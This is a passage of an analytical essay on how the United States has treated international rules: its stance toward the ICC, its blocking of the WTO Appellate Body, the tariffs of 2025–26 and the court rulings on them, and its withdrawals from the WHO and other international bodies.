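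Hendrickson quotes a blunter statement by Stephen Peter Rosen, a Harvard political scientist, that an imperial power enforces the rules of a hierarchy but "is not itself bound" by them. Rosen was not speaking for the government. Bolton, however, had argued in 1999 that the United States should not grant international law any validity, even when doing so seemed useful in the short term, because those who took it seriously wanted to constrain America.

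The United States also came to seek exemption from the court. Staying out did not fully protect American soldiers, because Article 12 of the treaty lets the court try citizens of non-members for crimes committed on a member's territory. Washington therefore persuaded the Security Council in July 2002 to shield non-members' peacekeepers from the court for a year, and it pressed individual governments to promise not to surrender Americans to the court. In 2005 it let the Council refer crimes in Darfur, in western Sudan, to the court, but the resolution protected personnel serving in Sudan from other non-member states. The court could try Sudanese suspects but not American soldiers sent there, although neither country was a member.

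The ABM Treaty withdrawal was different because it also freed Russia to build missile defences. The United States could accept this because it had far more money and technology to build its own. Promoting democracy meant changing a rule for every state, by making a government's right to be free from outside interference depend on how it ruled. But the United States considered that it already met this standard, so the change placed no new limit on its own conduct.

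### Resistance and what lasted

Other governments mostly resisted by continuing without the United States. The Los Angeles Times (2001) reported that France called the ABM Treaty crucial to strategic stability, but France could not save it. In *Russian President Vladimir Putin's response to the U.S. decision to withdraw*, Putin (2001) called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia, whose missiles could penetrate any defence. The day after the withdrawal took effect, Russia declared itself no longer bound by START II, an arms treaty that would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads. In 2018 Putin presented new nuclear weapons as an answer to the American withdrawal, which had more serious consequences than his mild statement in 2001 suggested.

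The criminal court opened on 1 July 2002 with 66 countries already committed, according to UN News' *Annan regrets US decision not to ratify International Criminal Court statute* (2002). The Kyoto Protocol came into force in 2005. Turkey's parliament refused to let American troops invade Iraq from its territory. Two weeks after Baghdad fell, North Korea told American officials that it had nuclear weapons, and Iran expanded its nuclear programme. Both programmes were decades old, but Monteiro thought the invasion had given both governments a reason to hurry.

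Jervis expected the attempt to remake the Middle East to fail because Americans would not support a long and expensive effort. He also predicted that some of the urge to transform the world would outlast Bush, since it came from American power and political culture as well as the president. He was right about the war, and the United States withdrew its troops from Iraq in 2011, although some returned in 2014 to fight the Islamic State. Monteiro described the withdrawals as a return to defensive dominance after the fighting had cost more than Washington expected.

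The evidence that American leaders want to transform other countries is mixed. Barack Obama had opposed the Iraq war, but in 2011 he joined an air campaign in Libya that began with a UN mandate to protect civilians and helped rebels overthrow the government. His administration also cooperated with the International Criminal Court and voted to refer Libya to it. Joe Biden held summits for democracy, yet when he left Afghanistan in 2021 he said that nation-building had never been the purpose of the war. Donald Trump went further in Riyadh in May 2025, ridiculing the "nation-builders" who had tried to remake the Middle East.

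Exemption from international law lasted longer. No president asked the Senate to approve the International Criminal Court's treaty, and Trump imposed sanctions on the court's officials. In June 2025, a month after the Riyadh speech, Trump bombed Iran's nuclear sites to stop the country from getting a nuclear weapon. The attack counts against the idea that preventive force required a missionary zeal to spread democracy. It is not clear evidence for Monteiro's theory either, because China had become a much stronger competitor by then.

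The wish to stay ahead of any rival has also continued under presidents who disagreed about democracy. A post on Duck of Minerva argued that Biden's economic measures against China were revisionist, and that the pursuit of primacy was pushing the United States to change the international order. Primacy is close to the first objective of the 1992 draft, but under that draft the United States was to achieve it partly by keeping other industrial countries content with the existing economic rules.

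## The United States disables the trade court it helped to create

The World Trade Organization (WTO) opened in January 1995 with a court to settle trade disputes. American negotiators had wanted such a court more than most others did, and the United States became its most frequent user. Since December 2019 the court has had too few judges to hear appeals because the United States has blocked new appointments.

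### Rulings that the loser could not block

A government that believes another WTO member has broken a trade agreement first asks it for consultations. If these do not settle the dispute within 60 days, the complaining government can ask for a panel, normally three trade specialists, to hear the case and write a report. From 1995 either side could appeal on points of law to the Appellate Body, which had seven members serving four-year terms, renewable once. Three of them heard each appeal.

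Under GATT, the older trade treaty, a panel's ruling took effect only if every government agreed, including the loser. Under the 1995 rules, members adopt a ruling unless all of them object, and the winner has no reason to. The losing government must then change its law or policy. If it does not, the winner can ask for permission to retaliate, usually with tariffs that match the damage. But appointments to the Appellate Body still needed the consent of every member, so a single government could block the court by refusing to approve them.

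In the 1980s the European Community had blocked several rulings the United States had won. Washington wanted rulings to take effect automatically, and it wanted the rules to cover services, patents and more of the trade in farm goods. Other governments wanted protection from Section 301 of the US Trade Act of 1974, under which American officials investigated foreign trade practices and decided for themselves whether to impose penalties. These governments got a rule requiring members to bring such disputes to the WTO, and in return they accepted rules that American companies wanted. This exchange fits Ikenberry's idea of self-binding.

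The United States has filed 124 complaints and the European Union 114, according to Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026). The White House Council of Economic Advisers calculated in 2018 that the United States had won about 86 percent of the cases it brought, slightly more than the average member. It lost most of the cases brought against it, but so did other defendants, since governments seldom pursue a case they expect to lose. Many of the American losses concerned duties on imports that officials considered unfairly cheap or subsidised. These duties protect steel and other industries with strong support in Congress, which therefore paid more attention to the losses than to the victories.

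### From seven judges to none

The United States first objected to individual judges. In 2011 the Obama administration declined to support a second term for Jennifer Hillman, the American member of the Appellate Body. Two years later it opposed a Kenyan candidate, James Gathii. In 2016 it refused a second term to Seung Wha Chang of South Korea, citing several rulings he had helped to write. Former members of the body protested that judges could not be independent if a government could remove them for their decisions.

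From 2017 the Trump administration blocked all appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body, regardless of the candidate. As terms ended, the number of judges fell to four by the end of 2017 and to three in 2018. Two more terms expired on 10 December 2019, leaving one judge (*U.S. Refusal to Appoint Members Renders WTO Appellate Body Unable to Hear*, 2020). The last judge left in November 2020.

Joe Biden kept the blockade. His administration joined talks on changing the dispute system and circulated a paper in July 2023, but the paper contained no proposals (Trade β Blog, *TIMELINE*, 2026). Members missed their own 2024 deadline for restoring a working system. On 25 September 2026, with Trump back in office, the United States blocked the start of appointments for the hundredth time (McLoone, *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*, 2026). By 24 November it had done so 102 times,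 against a proposal from 132 members.

Three presidents with different views on trade took part in the blockade, so Trump's personality is a poor explanation for it. He did, however, turn a dispute about particular judges into a shutdown.

### The case against the Appellate Body

In February 2020 the Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR), which conducts American trade policy, set out its complaints in full in its *Report on the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization*. The report traces American concerns back more than twenty years. Some concerned procedure, because the Appellate Body often took longer than the 90 days the rules allowed and let judges finish appeals after their terms had ended. USTR also objected that the judges reconsidered facts that panels were meant to establish, gave opinions on questions they did not need to decide, and treated their own past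 rulings as precedents.

The more important complaint was that the judges had created obligations that members had never agreed to. The longest dispute was over "zeroing", a method of calculating how far a foreign company's export prices fall below its home prices. Suppose a company charges 100 at home and makes two export sales, one at 90 and one at 110. Its average export price is 100, the same as its home price. The US Commerce Department would count the first sale as a gap of 10 and the second as zero, rather than minus 10, find an average gap of 5, and charge a duty. The Appellate Body repeatedly ruled against the method. American officials answered that the treaty does not mention zeroing and requires panels to accept a government's reading of an unclear provision if that reading is permissible.

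That argument is reasonable, though the treaty also requires a "fair comparison" of prices, and the judges had reason to think that ignoring half the evidence was unfair. The Congressional Research Service's *The World Trade Organization's (WTO's) Appellate Body* lists the main defences of the court: it had few resources, the agreements were often vague, and any court has some freedom in interpreting a vague text. The United States had also made the delays worse by leaving seats empty.

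The harsher *Statement on USTR Report on the Appellate Body* (IELP Blog, 2020) called the report "sophomoric" and pointed out that the United States had lost more cases than any other country. Those losses may explain Washington's anger, but they do not settle whether the judges had exceeded their powers.

Hillman, the judge whom Washington had dropped in 2011, gave a more useful diagnosis in testimony to the Senate Finance Committee (2020). She said the dispute system had grown strong while negotiation had stalled, and quoted the trade representative, Robert Lighthizer, complaining that governments sued for concessions they could never win by bargaining. WTO members can overrule the Appellate Body's interpretations, much as a legislature can correct a court by changing the law, but they normally act only by consensus, so disputed rulings tended to stand. Other members could have done more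 to fix this defect.

In late 2019 David Walker, New Zealand's ambassador, drafted a decision that met most of the United States' procedural complaints about the court. It would have confirmed the 90-day limit on appeals, restricted judges' service after their terms ended and stated that past rulings were not binding precedents. The United States rejected it, arguing that members first had to understand why the judges had ignored the existing rules. The objection had some merit, since a promise to obey rules already in force adds little. But the refusal suggests that officials also valued the freedom from adverse rulings that the blockade gave them.

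China's rise made that freedom more attractive. China joined the WTO in 2001, and its exports put many American manufacturers out of business. In 2011 the Appellate Body made it harder to treat Chinese state-owned companies as arms of the government when calculating anti-subsidy duties. American officials could conclude that the rules were helping a rival, which Cooley and colleagues had identified as a motive. That motive is only part of the explanation, because many of the zeroing cases came from allies such as the European Union, Japan and South Korea.

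### Appeals into the void

The blockade lets a government that loses before a panel stop the ruling from taking effect. Under the 1995 rules, members cannot adopt a panel's report while an appeal is pending, and an appeal to a court with no judges never ends. The winner therefore cannot obtain permission to retaliate. Trade lawyers call this an appeal into the void. Mail & Guardian counts 25 such appeals, four of them during the year before September 2026.

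The Biden administration used this escape in January 2023, when it appealed panel rulings against Trump's 2018 tariffs on steel and aluminium. The panels had rejected the American claim that the tariffs were a matter of national security. Disabling the court gave every other member the same escape. Indonesia had already used it in December 2022, after losing a case the European Union brought against its ban on exporting nickel ore. American exporters facing illegal barriers have lost much the same protection as exporters elsewhere.

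In 2020 the European Union, China, Brazil and others set up a substitute for the WTO's Appellate Body, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA). Its members promise to send appeals to arbitrators, under an existing WTO provision, and to obey the result. Arbitrators decided the first appeal under the MPIA, between Colombia and the European Union over frozen chips, in December 2022. The arrangement applies only between members, so it doesn't cover disputes with the United States, which has not joined. The European Union also changed its own law in 2021 so that it could retaliate against a government that blocked a ruling by appealing to the defunct Appellate Body.

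The WTO's director-general, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, calls it a "myth" that the system has stopped functioning, according to The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026). Governments still take disputes to panels, and many choose not to appeal, but they file far fewer cases than before. The Jakarta Post reports 55 new cases since the paralysis began, or about eight a year. Members filed nearly 600 in the WTO's first quarter-century, more than twenty a year.

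### The tariffs of 2025–26

Each WTO member has promised not to exceed a listed maximum tariff, called the bound rate, on each product. Members have also promised most-favoured-nation (MFN) treatment, which means that a lower tariff for one member must apply to all, apart from exceptions such as free-trade agreements. The American bound rate on cars is 2.5 percent, but by late 2025 the United States charged 15 percent on cars from the European Union and Japan, 10 percent on a quota of British cars, and 27.5 percent on cars from many other countries. All three rates were above the bound rate, and the differences between them conflicted with MFN treatment.

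On 2 April 2025 Trump announced a tariff of 10 percent on almost all imports and higher rates, of up to 50 percent, for about 60 trading partners. A week later he paused most of the higher rates to negotiate. According to the UBS Center (2026) at the University of Zurich, the average American tariff rose during the year from about 2.4 percent to 18.2 percent, a level last seen in the 1930s. China retaliated with its own tariffs. More than 20 other partners made deals or opened their markets further, which fits Walt's view of tariffs as a way to extract concessions. Bruegel's *Tariffs, deals and multilateral ideals* (2025) concludes that the tariffs and the deals are incompatible with WTO law.

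The successful challenge to Trump's tariffs came from American importers in US courts, and it concerned the president's powers rather than the country's international commitments. Trump had relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977, a successor to the wartime law that Nixon's lawyers had in mind for his 1971 surcharge. On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the Act does not let a president impose any tariffs. According to Ropes & Gray's *Supreme Court Strikes Down IEEPA Tariffs* (2026), the ruling removed both the "reciprocal" tariffs of April 2025 and earlier ones that Trump had justified by drug trafficking and migration.

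Four days later Trump put a 10 percent tariff on most imports under Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, a provision no president had used before. Congress wrote it soon after Nixon's surcharge, and it allows a tariff of up to 15 percent for 150 days to deal with "large and serious" balance-of-payments deficits. In May the US Court of International Trade ruled against this tariff too. The majority held that a modern trade deficit is not the kind of deficit Congress had meant in 1974, according to Mondaq's *Tariff Recovery Litigation* (2026). An appeal court suspended the judgment, and the tariff expired in July before the question was settled.

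The administration then turned to Section 301, the law that other governments had hoped to restrain in 1995. By late November 2026 the position was as follows:

| American law | Purpose | Main tariffs in 2025–26 | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEPA (1977) | Emergencies involving foreign threats | 10 percent or more on most imports | Unlawful, with refunds under way |
| Section 122 (1974) | Balance-of-payments deficits | 10 percent on most imports | Expired in July, appeal pending |
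| Section 301 (1974) | Unfair foreign trade practices | 10 or 12.5 percent on 60 economies, 25 percent on many Brazilian goods | In force, with a challenge to the wider tariffs |
| Section 232 (1962) | Threats to national security | Steel, aluminium, cars and others | Outside the Supreme Court's ruling |

USTR justified the tariffs on 60 economies on the grounds that those economies had failed to stop trade in goods made with forced labour. On 25 November it proposed further tariffs on 14 economies, including China, the European Union, Japan and India, for producing more than markets demand. News India Times' *Trump proposes new tariffs on China, Europe, India and other trade partners* (2026) gives the highest new rate as 20 percent, for China, while Kommersant's *США нашли способ восстановить ранее отмененные таможенные платежи* (2026) reports rates of up to 35 percent. Section 301 tariffs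 last four years and the government can renew them, so they may last longer than those the Supreme Court struck down.

On 24 November Brazil asked the WTO for a panel on the two sets of Section 301 duties it faces, and the United States objected (WTO, *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States*, 2026). A defendant can block a panel only once, so Brazil can get one by asking again. If Brazil then wins, the United States can block the ruling by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case.

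### What the United States wants from the WTO

In a December 2025 paper, the United States argued that MFN treatment no longer suited a world in which members run their economies so differently. It wanted groups of members to be able to make agreements among themselves, fewer special rights for large developing countries, and stricter reporting of subsidies. It also wanted each member to be the sole judge of its own security interests. These proposals would legalise much of what it was already doing, much as the IMF's 1978 amendment had legalised floating currencies. Some of them also have merit in their own right. Other members complain about subsidies too, and a rule that gives each of 166 members a veto makes most changes impossible.

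Trade ministers discussed reform in Yaoundé, Cameroon, from 26 to 30 March 2026. They closed the conference without a general declaration or an agreement on reform, according to the World Economic Forum's *MC14 in Yaoundé* (2026), and sent a draft plan back to Geneva. They also let a ban on customs duties on electronic transmissions, such as software downloads and streaming, expire after 28 years. Down To Earth's *WTO MC14* (2026) reports that the United States wanted a permanent ban, or at least a long one, while Brazil would accept only about two years. Either country could have ended the deadlock by giving way, so the campaign group Third World Network (2026) oversimplified when it blamed the United States for showing how one member can prevent a result.

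Sixty members had agreed by May to keep the ban among themselves. Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026) reports that in October the United States criticised Okonjo-Iweala for accepting the deposit of their agreement at the WTO, and the European Union defended her. The American criticism was hard to reconcile with the American wish for more agreements among groups of members.

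Talks continued through the autumn. Trade β Blog's *WTO REFORM* (2026) found many papers but little prospect of agreement before the next ministerial conference, due in 2028. At the November meeting the United States said it had identified 56 cases between 2000 and 2019 in which the Appellate Body had departed from the agreements, and that it could not accept a working court while members were still discussing reform. Colombia, speaking for the 132 members, replied that the talks were no reason to leave the seats empty. Nearly seven years after publishing their complaints, American officials still offered no list of changes that would end the blockade.

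### Whether rules-based trade will return

Some scholars expect the rules to survive. In *The Future of Global Governance and World Order* (2025), which introduces essays on the effects of Trump's second term, Leeds, Mosley and colleagues list Invernizzi and Dür's essay among those predicting continuity. Invernizzi and Dür argue that the United States never followed a consistent free-trade policy. It cut tariffs in the 1950s while protecting some industries, and Nixon imposed his surcharge while tariff cuts from an earlier GATT round were taking effect. The trading system survived these contradictions, so they think it can survive the present ones.

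They compare trade policies on two scales, the strength of protectionist pressure and the importance of security in trade decisions. American policy in 2025 was very protectionist, but most restrictions in the data they examined had no stated security reason. They consider this good news because protectionism tends to provoke opposition at home. Voters turn against tariffs as prices rise, industries that already have protection lose interest in tariffs on other goods, and companies that import parts or export goods begin to lobby. In polls they cite, 58 percent of Americans said in March 2025 that tariffs hurt the economy, up from 45 percent in 2019. Of 331 Texas executives surveyed that August, 48 percent reported harm from tariffs and 2 percent reported benefits.

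Events in 2026 partly support them. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, in part by campaigning on living costs that tariffs had raised. Other governments mostly kept to the rules when trading with one another. *India's WTO moment is now* (Ravi, 2026) reports, citing WTO figures, that world trade in goods grew by 4.2 percent in 2025, faster than the year before, and that about 72 percent of world trade still takes place on MFN terms. The share was about 80 percent before the tariffs.

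Other evidence goes against their prediction that tariffs on everything would give way to narrower protection. The administration replaced each broad tariff that fell with another, and it proposed the November tariffs three weeks after losing the elections. Trump would almost certainly veto any law to stop him. They did not set a date, so their prediction may yet come true under a later president. Michael Froman, who was Obama's trade representative when the United States rejected Chang, takes the opposite view in *After the Trade War*, where he declares the trading system dead because the WTO can no longer negotiate, monitor or enforce its members' promises.

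Invernizzi and Dür themselves make an exception for security. The Soviet Union was outside the trading system during the Cold War, but China is at its centre, and they doubt that anyone can say whether the system would survive a war over Taiwan.

Their argument is also stronger for tariffs than for the court. Shoppers and importers notice when a tariff raises prices, and a president can lower it. Few voters notice that the Appellate Body has no members, and appointing them would mean accepting rulings against American industries again. Biden kept it empty for four years with no visible political damage.

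## The United States leaves international organisations, 2017–2026

The United States remained in the WTO while disabling its appeals court, but it left other bodies. On 7 January 2026, Donald Trump ordered his government to withdraw from 66 international bodies. Two weeks later, the United States completed its exit from the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN agency that coordinates responses to epidemics. American officials had helped to found the WHO and several of the 66 bodies.

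### Exits, returns and second exits

Trump began in January 2017, in his first week as president, by pulling out of the Trans-Pacific Partnership. The main exits that followed are these:

| Agreement or body | First-term exit | Under Biden | Second-term exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Human Rights Council | June 2018 | Seat from January 2022 | February 2025 |
| UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency | December 2018 | Rejoined July 2023 | Due 31 December 2026 |
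| Paris Agreement on climate change | 4 November 2020 | Rejoined 19 February 2021 | 27 January 2026 |
| World Health Organization | Notice in July 2020 | Notice cancelled January 2021 | 22 January 2026 |
| Iran nuclear deal | May 2018 | No return | |
| Treaty banning intermediate-range missiles | August 2019 | No return | |
| Open Skies Treaty on surveillance flights | November 2020 | No return | |

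Joe Biden reversed withdrawals fastest where a letter from the president was enough. He cancelled the notice of withdrawal from the WHO on his first day in office, according to Newser's *US Says It Has Finalized Withdrawal From WHO*. The United States did not rejoin UNESCO until 2023, because American law barred payments to UN agencies that had admitted Palestine and Congress first had to allow an exception.

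The Paris Agreement shows how much an exit clause can slow a government down. No party could give notice until three years after the agreement came into force, and leaving took another year. Trump announced in June 2017 that he would leave, but the exit took effect only on 4 November 2020 (21st Century Chronicle), the day after the election he lost. The United States was outside the agreement for 107 days. By his second term the three years had passed, so he could give notice on 27 January 2025. The exit took effect exactly a year later, according to the United Nations' *United States of America* (2025), the formal notification to other governments.

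After 2021, other governments had reason to doubt that American commitments to international rules would last beyond the president who had agreed to them, and the second round of exits proved them right.

### The World Health Organization

Trump gave notice that the United States would leave the WHO on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. A year later, the Department of Health and Human Services repeated his reasons in *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026), accusing the WHO of mishandling COVID-19, failing to reform and giving in to political pressure from its members. The first charge has some basis. The WHO at one point advised people against wearing masks, and it maintained until 2024 that the virus was not airborne, according to *US completes withdrawal from World Health Organization*, an Associated Press report in The Independent.

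In his order, quoted in Colorado Politics' *US officially leaves the World Health Organization* (2026), Trump also complained of "unfairly onerous payments" and said that China contributed nearly 90 percent less. This comparison combines dues, which depend mainly on the size of a WHO member's economy, with voluntary contributions. The United States paid about $111 million a year in dues and about $570 million in voluntary contributions, according to The Independent. It could therefore have stopped about five-sixths of its payments without leaving. China's dues were about two-thirds of the American ones, so most of the gap came from voluntary US contributions.

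The legality of the US exit from the WHO is disputed. The WHO's constitution has no withdrawal clause, but when Congress approved membership in 1948, it reserved a right to leave after a year's notice, provided the country paid what it owed for the current fiscal year. The WHO has pointed to this condition, according to Fierce Healthcare's *US to officially exit WHO despite unpaid fees totaling $260M*. The State Department denied that the law required payment before withdrawal and refused to pay the outstanding sum, which was between $260 million and $280 million. Lawrence Gostin, a health law specialist at Georgetown University, called this a clear violation of American law that Trump was "highly likely to get away with", in a Reuters report published by Prothom Alo as *US withdraws from the World Health Organization*.

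### Sixty-six bodies at once

In February 2025 Trump told the Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, to review every intergovernmental organisation and treaty to which the United States belonged. Trump acted on Rubio's findings in January 2026 with a memorandum on leaving some of them. The memorandum, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), covers 35 bodies outside the UN system and 31 within it.

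The Trump administration said in the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026) that the organisations it was leaving no longer served American interests. JURIST's *Trump orders US withdrawal from 66 international organizations, including UN climate bodies* (2026) quotes the administration's complaint that many of them promote "radical climate policies, global governance, and ideological programs".

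By a rough count, a quarter of the bodies deal with climate, energy or the environment. They include the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, the 1992 treaty under which governments negotiate about global warming, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses the science. Others work on women's rights, children in war or people of African descent. Trump also withdrew from the International Cotton Advisory Committee, which does not appear to have limited American power, from a group that combats piracy in Asia, and from the Global Counterterrorism Forum, which the United States had launched with Turkey in 2011.

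Only some of these exits are withdrawals in the legal sense. For UN bodies, Trump defined withdrawal as "ceasing participation in or funding to those entities to the extent permitted by law". He needed this definition because many of these bodies have no membership to give up. The Department of Economic and Social Affairs, for example, is an office of the UN secretariat funded by the UN's regular budget, and the United States owes 22 percent of that budget as long as it belongs to the UN. The UN Population Fund relies on voluntary contributions, so a government withdraws by ending its contributions, as earlier Republican presidents had done.

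The memorandum did not end American membership of the climate convention, which is a treaty. The government notified the UN of its withdrawal on 27 February 2026, and the withdrawal takes effect on 27 February 2027, according to the UN's notification for the treaty, *United States of America* (2026). The United States remains a party until then, even if it sends no one to the meetings.

Leaving the UN climate convention (UNFCCC) will be harder to reverse than leaving the Paris Agreement. A country that leaves the convention also leaves the agreements made under it, as Carbon Brief's *What Trump’s US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean* explains. Biden rejoined Paris by letter, but a later president would have to rejoin the convention first. The Senate approved the convention in 1992, and lawyers disagree about whether that approval still holds or a president would need another two-thirds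 vote in the Senate.

Trump did not take the United States out of the UN itself, where it has a veto in the Security Council, or the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, where it has the largest share of votes. He also kept it in the agencies for nuclear inspections, civil aviation and telecommunications. He gave no reasons for staying in these bodies and noted that the review was continuing, but their uses are fairly clear. In November 2025 the Security Council endorsed his peace plan for Gaza, which gave the plan a legal standing that he could not have given it alone. The telecommunications agency sets technical standards, and the administration wants American standards to prevail in new technologies.

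### Sanctions on the criminal court

The United States had never joined the International Criminal Court, so it could not leave, but Trump imposed sanctions on the court's officials. In 2020 he sanctioned its prosecutor, Fatou Bensouda, and one of her colleagues because they were investigating alleged crimes in Afghanistan, including some by American personnel. Biden lifted the sanctions in April 2021. Trump issued a new sanctions order on 6 February 2025, less than three months after the court issued an arrest warrant for Benjamin Netanyahu, the Israeli prime minister, over the war in Gaza. By the end of 2025 his government had sanctioned eleven officials, eight of them judges.

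The sanctions freeze any property these officials have in the United States and forbid Americans to do business with them. In practice they reach much further, because banks and technology companies everywhere depend on the American market and would rather drop a customer than risk a penalty. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the court, has described losing access to credit cards and online accounts in Europe.

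The American argument against the International Criminal Court has hardly changed since 2002. Washington denies that the court may try citizens of non-members, which include Israel. The court counts Palestine as a member and so claims authority over crimes committed in Gaza. Biden also called the prosecutor's request for a warrant against Netanyahu "outrageous". But Trump went further than George W. Bush, who had mainly tried to protect American citizens from the court. Trump extended that protection to an ally's leader and punished individual judges for their decisions.

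Seventy-nine member states defended the International Criminal Court in a joint statement, and it has kept working. In October 2025 it convicted a militia leader, Ali Kushayb, of crimes in Darfur. The United States had allowed the Security Council to refer the Darfur case to the court in 2005.

### The administration's case

The administration explained its reasons most fully in the White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025), released on 4 December 2025, according to Lawfare. The strategy argues that American leaders after the Cold War sought permanent domination of the world, which was neither possible nor desirable. It says they let allies shift the cost of their defence onto Americans and bet on free trade, which damaged the industry on which American power depends. It therefore says the United States will stop "propping up the entire world order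 like Atlas".

The strategy also objects to the institutions themselves. It describes some as anti-American and many others as part of a movement to dissolve the sovereignty of individual states. Rubio and the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., made a similar argument when the WHO exit took effect. Their *Joint Statement by Secretary of State Rubio and Secretary of Health* (2026) said the country was "freeing itself from its constraints".

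Finally, they complain that the order helps rivals. Successive governments expected open markets to draw China into the rules-based order. Instead, according to the strategy, China "got rich and powerful" and used its wealth to its own advantage. At his confirmation hearing in January 2025, Rubio called the postwar order obsolete and "a weapon being used against us". Kennedy told the WHO's annual assembly in May 2025 that China had exerted "undue influence" over the organisation while the United States paid the largest share, according to WIBC's *Trump Administration Finalizes U.S. Withdrawal From WHO*.

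Some writers outside the government have defended revision on other grounds. The National Interest's *What Trump Gets Right About U.S. Foreign Policy* argues that allies began to listen only once Trump had convincingly threatened to abandon the old commitments. Earlier presidents asked allies to pay more and got little, because their internationalism reassured the allies that America would stay regardless. Porter (2018), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, called the "liberal order" and its supposed collapse a myth that the foreign-policy establishment uses to rule some ideas out of debate. But Porter was criticising American primacy, which the administration wants to keep.

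Stokes (2018), in *Trump, American hegemony and the future of the liberal international order*, is less hostile to the old arrangement. He argues that American primacy allowed the country's elites to shape the world to suit American interests, while other centres of power also flourished. That created a lasting difficulty in reconciling the coalition's interests with those of the United States alone, which the official Paul Nitze had noticed in the late 1950s.

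The argument about cost is strongest for alliances. At The Hague in June 2025, NATO members promised to raise defence spending to 5 percent of national income, and they would probably not have done so without pressure from Trump and fear of Russia. But the United States stayed in NATO, and where it could get something by threatening to leave, it mostly made the threat without carrying it out. The bodies it did leave cost it very little. Its payments to the WHO, the most expensive of them, came to about 0.01 percent of federal spending.

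Sovereignty is a weaker reason for most of these exits. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change writes reports, and each party to the Paris Agreement chooses its own emissions target. The sovereignty argument is stronger against the International Criminal Court, which claims jurisdiction over citizens of states that never accepted it. The administration is also selective about whose sovereignty it defends. The strategy supports "the sovereign rights of nations", yet it calls for countries in the Americas that depend heavily on the United States to sign contracts exclusively with American companies. It also commits the United States to pushing foreign competitors out of the region.

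The exits may have increased the influence of America's rivals. If China has too much influence in the WHO, an American departure gives it more. The United States still had leverage, which weakens the argument that the WHO was beyond reform and that the United States should not pay for an organisation China had captured. According to Prothom Alo, a proposal that the administration reviewed in 2025 suggested pressing for reforms and American leadership of the WHO instead of replacing it.

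### Walt's predatory hegemon

Stephen Walt, a political scientist at Harvard, does not think the administration has found a better way to serve the national interest. In *The Predatory Hegemon*, Walt (2026) defines such a hegemon as a dominant great power that treats its dealings with others as zero-sum and arranges them so that it always gains more than its partners. It prefers a deal that benefits it and harms its partner to one in which both gain but the partner gains more.

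A hypothetical choice between two deals shows how odd this preference is. Under the first, the leader gains 2 and its partner loses 1, while under the second, the leader gains 5 and its partner gains 7. A government that cares about its own gain takes the second deal. A predatory hegemon takes the first, even though it gains 3 less, because it ends up 3 ahead of its partner instead of 2 behind.

All great powers bargain hard, and Walt accepts that earlier American governments sometimes did so with friends, as when Nixon stopped selling gold in 1971 and when Eisenhower put pressure on Britain, France and Israel over their attack on Egypt in 1956. A predatory hegemon differs from an ordinary one in how it treats its allies. An ordinary hegemon tries to get the better of its rivals but imposes unfair burdens on allies only when it has to, because it believes their prosperity makes it safer.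 A predatory hegemon exploits rivals and allies alike, demands public displays of deference, and distrusts any rule or institution that would limit what it can take.

Among Walt's examples from international organisations, the best comes from the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, which the United States did not leave. In October 2025 its members were due to approve a charge on ships' emissions. The US administration threatened the plan's supporters with tariffs and sanctions, and one delegate said that the Americans were "behaving like gangsters". Governments postponed the vote for a year.

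He expects the strategy to fail because the United States now has a competitor of similar economic and military weight, so other states have an alternative. After Trump raised tariffs on Indian goods to 50 percent in August 2025, Narendra Modi flew to China for a summit in Tianjin with Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Canada set out to double its exports to countries other than the United States within a decade, and the European Union signed trade deals with Indonesia, Mexico and the South American bloc Mercosur. Bilateral deals are also hard to police. In late 2025 the administration opened an investigation into whether China had kept its 2020 promise to buy American exports.

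Allies will stop believing Trump's threats to withdraw military protection if he never carries them out, but if he does, he loses the leverage that protection gave him.

Walt expects the United States to become poorer, less secure and less influential, though he considers it too strong and too well placed for a grand coalition to form against it. He thinks the decline may come suddenly after a long period in which little seems to change, which makes his forecast hard to test. So far, many partners have given way. The European Union accepted a one-sided trade deal in July 2025, partly to keep American support for Ukraine, and Japan and South Korea promised large investments. Countries can sell their goods elsewhere more easily than they can replace American protection or the dollar. One of the essays that Leeds and colleagues introduce finds growing discontent with the dollar but no other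 asset able to take over its functions.

Walt argues that Trump's character and his belief in American leverage explain the policy better than the distribution of power does, since a return to several great powers should have made Washington more careful with its friends. If he is right, the United States is leaving because its president overestimates how well it can do outside these organisations, not because its prospects outside them have improved.

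Predation explains the tariffs and the threats over shipping better than it explains the 66 exits, because the United States extracts nothing from other countries by leaving a cotton committee or a forum on water. Domestic hostility to climate policy and to programmes for women and minorities explains more of the exits.

### Sabotage, or rule by a clique

At the start of Trump's first term, Ikenberry (2017) had made a broader accusation in *The Plot Against American Foreign Policy*: the world's most powerful state had "begun to sabotage the order it created". He thought that earlier orders had usually been destroyed by others rather than by the states that built them. He argued that Trump misunderstood what the United States gained from its restraint. It gave up some leverage over weaker states, and in return it had friends who were willing to cooperate, gave it access to Europe and East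 Asia, and helped to pay for the American troops they hosted.

When Ikenberry wrote of "sabotage", Trump had done little beyond leaving the Trans-Pacific Partnership, and Ikenberry relied mostly on Trump's statements. Events since then have supported Ikenberry on the direction of policy. He expected Trump to win slightly better terms from some partners but lose much more in trust, and he expected countries that had counted on the American system to make other plans. "Sabotage" is still too strong for much of what happened, because it suggests a wish to destroy the whole order, and Trump has kept the United States in the institutions where its votes carry the most weight.

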